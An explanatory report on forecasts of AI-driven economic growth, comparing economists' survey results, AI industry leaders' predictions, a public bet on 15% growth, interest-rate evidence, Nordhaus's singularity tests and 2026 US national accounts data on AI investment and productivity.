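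Median forecasts don't show the most extreme views. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11%. At 32% a year, the US economy would become about 260 times as large in twenty years. Superforecasters earned the name mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions with much shorter horizons, so their record helps little in deciding which of them to trust about 2050.

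The scenario probabilities are respondents' predictions of which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best match for 2030, which is not the same as the chance that AI will have every ability in that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the institute's continuing panel survey, drew criticism for how it reported answers to this kind of question, and the institute revised the text.

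### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they pooled the economists' probability distributions for growth to 2030 and divided the total variance into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
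|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore contributed roughly fifty times as much as disagreement about its progress. Both were small compared with each economist's own uncertainty.

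The last share is tiny partly because most economists expect even rapid progress to change growth very little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that gap in probability changes the overall forecast by 0.13 points. If it raised growth to 30%, the same gap would change the forecast by nearly four points. The middle half of the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

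The scenarios also combine progress in software with progress in robots. Two economists who imagine different robots in the rapid scenario would appear to disagree about economics when they disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions expected software to progress faster than described and robots to progress more slowly.

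The two conclusions may be compatible. Economists who mostly expect modest effects could disagree with each other mainly about economics, but with people at AI companies mainly about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme beliefs about AI's abilities.

### Later surveys

In February 2026, the institute's LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than respondents in the main survey had, but the panel's economic forecasts were hardly different. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported another result from the institute, that about 80% of each group thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. That question wasn't about output, and someone who expects 4% growth could easily agree.

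Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a more recent poll, in which macroeconomists expected growth to continue. Their most common forecast was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

### Forecasts from people who build AI

People in the AI industry have given much higher numbers:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond".
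- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the *New York Times* in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year, as Moll and Imas report.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended in August 2026 "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s".
- Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post, but in September wrote only that "AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year", according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026).
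- Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI progress came to resemble a singularity, a prospect Clark called outlandish, EconoTimes reported in October.

Moll and Imas read Douglas's remark as a forecast of 100% growth a year, but two doublings within a decade would require growth of only 15% a year. Clark's figure implies growth of about 8% a year from roughly $30 trillion in 2025, and less if the figure includes inflation.

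Most of these statements are about what AI *could* do, so they aren't directly comparable with the survey's medians. Even so, Amodei's range starts above 9.3%, the AI experts' 90th percentile for 2050 under rapid progress. Company leaders may know about models that outsiders haven't seen, which helps them judge how soon AI will be able to do more work, but helps much less in judging how quickly hospitals and building firms will change. They also benefit when investors expect enormous growth, which may lead them to overestimate it. Moll and Imas suggest another reason for overestimates, which is that people in AI extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

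Economists' published forecasts have a different weakness, which is that several reuse the same method or numbers. Studies of Europe from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both adapt Acemoglu's formula, and the Bank for International Settlements based its productivity assumption partly on a Goldman Sachs forecast. AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth in 12 of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's extended list, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen separate studies would be.

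The two higher figures on the list are 18%, from Korinek and Suh's simulations, and 30%, from Epoch AI's *GATE*. Ege Erdil, *GATE*'s lead author, doesn't personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years. He expects growth that fast to take longer.

### A bet on 15% growth

Karger and colleagues paid experts by the hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, so nobody earned more for an accurate forecast. Moll has since bet money on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the two sides settled in posts on the social network X on 15–16 August.

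The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gave Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000. It also listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth modes, on the other side. The August document lists neither Patel nor Hanson, so either the bet has grown or the November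 article is wrong.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. If both sides want to make money, the fast-growth side thinks the chance is above 20% and the other side thinks it is below. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls this a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

The result will be only a limited test of whether growth becomes explosive. Moll would win even if growth reached an extraordinary 12% a year from 2030. The fast-growth side could win with a single year of 15% growth, half the usual threshold for explosive growth. An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders sets a condition closer to that threshold. One way for Barnett to win, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, is for gross world product to rise more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043.

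The odds may also understate the confidence of those betting on a jump in growth. If output per person jumps by 15%, they will probably be richer anyway, and an extra $100,000 will matter less to them. Someone who puts the chance at 25% might therefore reasonably refuse a bet at four to one. This applies less to MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

### What interest rates should show

The same reasoning applies to saving. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if people expect very fast growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the interest rate has to rise until the two match. In the standard model,

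real interest rate = d + γ × expected growth of consumption per person

where d measures how much people prefer to have things now, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer.

If d is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. Even a 20% chance of 30% growth in a given year, with 2% growth otherwise, would raise the rate for that year to 8.6%. The risk of human extinction should also raise rates, because saving is pointless if nobody will be alive to spend the money. High rates alone therefore couldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, but low rates suggest that they expect neither soon.

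Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% a year above inflation through 2025, and real rates had not soared by early 2026. These rates are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in imminent explosive growth, but they fit the economists' forecasts. A 14% chance of one extra percentage point of growth would raise the real rate by only about 0.14 points, too little to notice among the other influences on bond prices.

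Low interest rates reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. A few people who foresee explosive growth can borrow heavily or bet against long-term bonds, but they may run out of money before rates rise. If they expect extinction, they can benefit only by borrowing and spending beforehand.

Fast growth might also fail to raise interest rates because it makes some people poorer. The growth in the equation is the growth savers expect in their own consumption, so a worker who expects AI to multiply output but destroy wages has good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save as a precaution when the future could be very good or very bad. These objections are weaker if machines become extremely profitable, because firms would then compete to borrow money to build them.

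A rise in real rates would be ambiguous too. Econbrowser reports that the largest cloud computing companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. Borrowing on that scale could raise real rates even if the investment never paid off.

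## Tests for acceleration in national accounts

If growth has begun to accelerate, official figures for output, productivity, investment and prices should show it, whereas interest rates reflect only what investors expect. In US statistics up to the third quarter of 2026, investment in computing has risen sharply and workers' share of income has fallen to a record low. Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade, but only to about its average since 1947.

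### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked what the statistics would look like if information technology were pushing the economy towards ever faster growth. Consumers might spend a rising share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper, until the fastest-improving industries make up most of the economy. Or firms might replace workers with computers so easily that production comes to depend mostly on computers. Both require an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1, but computers' falling share of income suggests it is below 1.

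In a typical simulation of Nordhaus's, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and σ between information capital and labour is 1.25. Growth accelerates although the pace of innovation never changes. A simplified version shows why. If the capital stock grows as fast as output, then

growth = 10% × s / (1 − s)

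where s is capital's share of income. Growth is 2% a year when s is one sixth, 10% when it is one half, and 30% when it is three quarters. With σ at 1.25, s rises by 2% of its own level each year, so it takes about 75 years to go from one sixth to three quarters. An acceleration of this kind would give decades of warning.

Nordhaus derived six predictions and checked them against US data. The last column compares them with figures from 2026.

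| Prediction | Nordhaus's data | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing | Close to its long-run average |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Capital goods become much cheaper | No, most prices fell slowly | Computer prices are rising |
| Capital grows relative to output | No, it was slowly falling | Investment is booming, mainly in computing |
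| Information technology becomes a larger part of capital | Yes, slowly | Probably rising faster |
| Wage growth speeds up | No, it was slowing | Still slow |

Four of the six predictions failed. The other two held, but at the rates Nordhaus found, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital would each take about a century or more to approach 100%.

The tests are best at detecting a gradual takeover by computers. A machine that could suddenly do most jobs could arrive without decades of rising shares beforehand, so the failed tests are weak evidence about whether one will. The wage test also depends on Nordhaus's model, in which better machines make workers more valuable, whereas in Korinek and Suh's simulations wages collapse while output grows rapidly.

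### Which indicators have moved

Output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest rate in six years, but quarterly figures are erratic, and the first estimate for this quarter was 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

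Productivity rose 5.0% over the year in non-financial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing. The 5.0% rise is the release's best sign of acceleration, but it covers only one year.

Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year. These figures are consistent with machines replacing workers, but also with companies charging more because they face little competition, since non-financial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%.

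Equipment prices have recently risen, which counts against acceleration on Nordhaus's test. The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026) reports a Minneapolis Federal Reserve finding that prices of video and information-processing equipment fell by 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019, but were up 12.2% through July 2026. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after decades of decline. Demand for chips has outrun supply. Yet the cost of computing power on leading AI chips has fallen steeply in recent years, as Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen show in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026). The measured price of computing therefore depends partly on how well statisticians adjust for improvements in chips.

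Investment has changed the most. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the first estimate for the third quarter, with computers and related equipment up 37.4% and software up 9.6%. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) calculates that real spending on computers and software has risen by 62% since early 2022. But other business investment fell year on year for six straight quarters up to early 2026, so much of the boom has replaced other kinds of capital.

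### Data centres and imported chips

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). But growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026) and about 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. The four quarters together average roughly 2.2%, below the average of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026).

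Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. Any productivity gain would come later, when the people and firms using the AI produced more per hour. Investment figures therefore can't show that AI is raising productivity.

Investment figures also overstate how much the spending adds to US output, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company imports servers for $100 million, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians then subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) explain why these imports may continue in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*. Each generation of equipment is more powerful and cheaper for what it does, but firms have to keep buying new machines to benefit.

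Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts (reported in Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Without that subtraction, AI would have accounted for more than half of growth instead of about a third. For the year to the second quarter, subtracting net imports lowers Knightley's estimate of AI's share from 44% to 36%.

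Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Including data centre buildings and power stations would make investment's contribution somewhat larger. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports an estimate that AI equipment imports cut growth by 1.5 percentage points, and concludes that AI is holding the economy back. That conclusion is misleading, because subtracting imports only cancels spending that statisticians have already counted as investment.

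Estimates for 2025 varied even more. According to Gizmodo (2026), the economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information equipment and software, while the chief economist of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero". Imports explain part of the gap. Low total growth also raises the share, since a contribution of one percentage point is a quarter of 4% growth but all of 1% growth.

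None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Builders and money might have gone into housing instead, where investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. On the other hand, rising technology shares have made households richer, and Knightley estimates that this has added consumer spending worth about 0.44% of GDP. This is a gain in demand that could reverse if share prices fell.

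### More code, few more products

Software is a good place to look for productivity gains from AI, because programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effect of AI coding tools from the first lines of code to the finished product. The study combines public data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with internal Microsoft records covering more than 100,000 developers.

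AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports increases of 741% in lines of code and 20% in releases. In both accounts, most of the gain in coding is lost before the software reaches users. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Suppose a 180% rise in coding leads to 30% more releases, while people do the same amount of reviewing, testing and planning as before. Under the CES formula with this elasticity, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 33% in total, so speeding up coding alone could add little more.

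Further progress would have to come from the other steps, such as reviewing and testing code, which AI can also do. The estimate describes how teams worked with the tools they had, so it may change as firms reorganise. The app figures are more discouraging for output, because people have limited time to use software and apps that nobody opens add little to welfare or sales.

### What GDP leaves out

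GDP counts what people buy, so it largely misses the benefit of free services. A chatbot that replaces a paid consultation may even lower GDP. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of US households pay for AI tools, typically $20–30 a month, so the value people get from AI could be far larger than what they spend on it.

Changes in quality are also hard to measure. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in prices can look like a fall in output unless they measure the price change correctly. They also value the software that firms write for their own use mainly by what it costs to write. If AI halves that cost, recorded investment may fall even though the software is just as good.

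Firms' preparations for AI can also hide gains. When employees spend time retraining or redesigning their work, they create something of value to the firm, but GDP counts little of it. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, once the preparations start to raise output. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, compares the present with 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity growth picked up about a decade later. Messer, whose company sells AI, expects the delay for AI to be five to eight years.

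These errors could hide a modest improvement, but not explosive growth. If official growth were 2.5% and true growth were 10%, the statistics for an economy of about $30 trillion with some 130 million households would have to miss new benefits worth about $17,000 per household in the first year, and further new benefits every year after that. If true growth were 30%, the first-year figure would be about $63,000. If every household got $1,000 a year of uncounted value from free AI, that would be a one-time increase in output of about 0.4%.

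The same reasoning applies to the J-curve, because uncounted preparation lowers measured growth only while it takes up a rising share of people's work. To hide 7.5 points of growth, firms would have to move roughly another 7.5% of the economy's work into preparation each year, which they couldn't do for long. Errors in chip prices matter even less for US output, because correcting the price of an imported chip raises real investment and real imports together.

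GDP has always missed some benefits, as De Long's correction for new goods illustrates. Growth could accelerate without showing up in GDP only if these missing benefits were growing much faster than they used to.

### What should appear first, and how soon

Soto and colleagues expect AI to become more capable and cheaper first, then firms to invest in it and adopt it, and only then productivity and employment to change across the economy. In July 2026 they judged that the evidence fitted a building phase. Productivity had grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in others, but both trends had been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap would be an early sign that AI was responsible.

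The theories differ on what should come before faster growth:

- If weak links dominate, spending shifts towards the work that machines can't do, and large gains in a few industries barely raise the total.
- If machines replace people in most production, labour's share of income falls and investment takes a rising share of output.
- If AI first speeds up its own development, the evidence appears inside AI companies before it appears in GDP.

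The fall in labour's share and the investment boom look like the beginning of broad replacement, while the software study's results look more like the effect of weak links. All of this could happen at once in an economy that has automated only some work.

Growth figures alone take a long time to settle the matter because they vary so much. Suppose that growth in a typical year differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, and that these deviations are independent. To be reasonably confident that the trend has risen, the average has to exceed the old trend by two standard errors, which takes

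years of data = (2 × 1.5 / extra growth)²

| Extra growth per year | Years of data needed | Roughly whose forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | about 1,800 | Acemoglu |
| 0.68 points | 19 | Aghion and Bunel |
| 1 point | 9 | Economists, if AI progress is rapid |
| 3 points | 1 | Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, in its final year |

Aghion and Bunel's forecast covers only ten years, so the whole gain could begin and end without being clearly visible in total growth. US productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points a year above the previous cycle's average, which is also too small an improvement to be conclusive, because the formula's threshold after nearly seven years is about 1.2 points.

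Smooth hyperbolic growth would be hard to recognise too. Without random shocks, Roodman's curve starting from 3% a year reaches only 3.6% after ten years and 4.5% after twenty. If world growth varies as much as the formula assumes, it would take about two decades to distinguish that curve from steady 3% growth, whereas growth of 30% would be obvious within a year.
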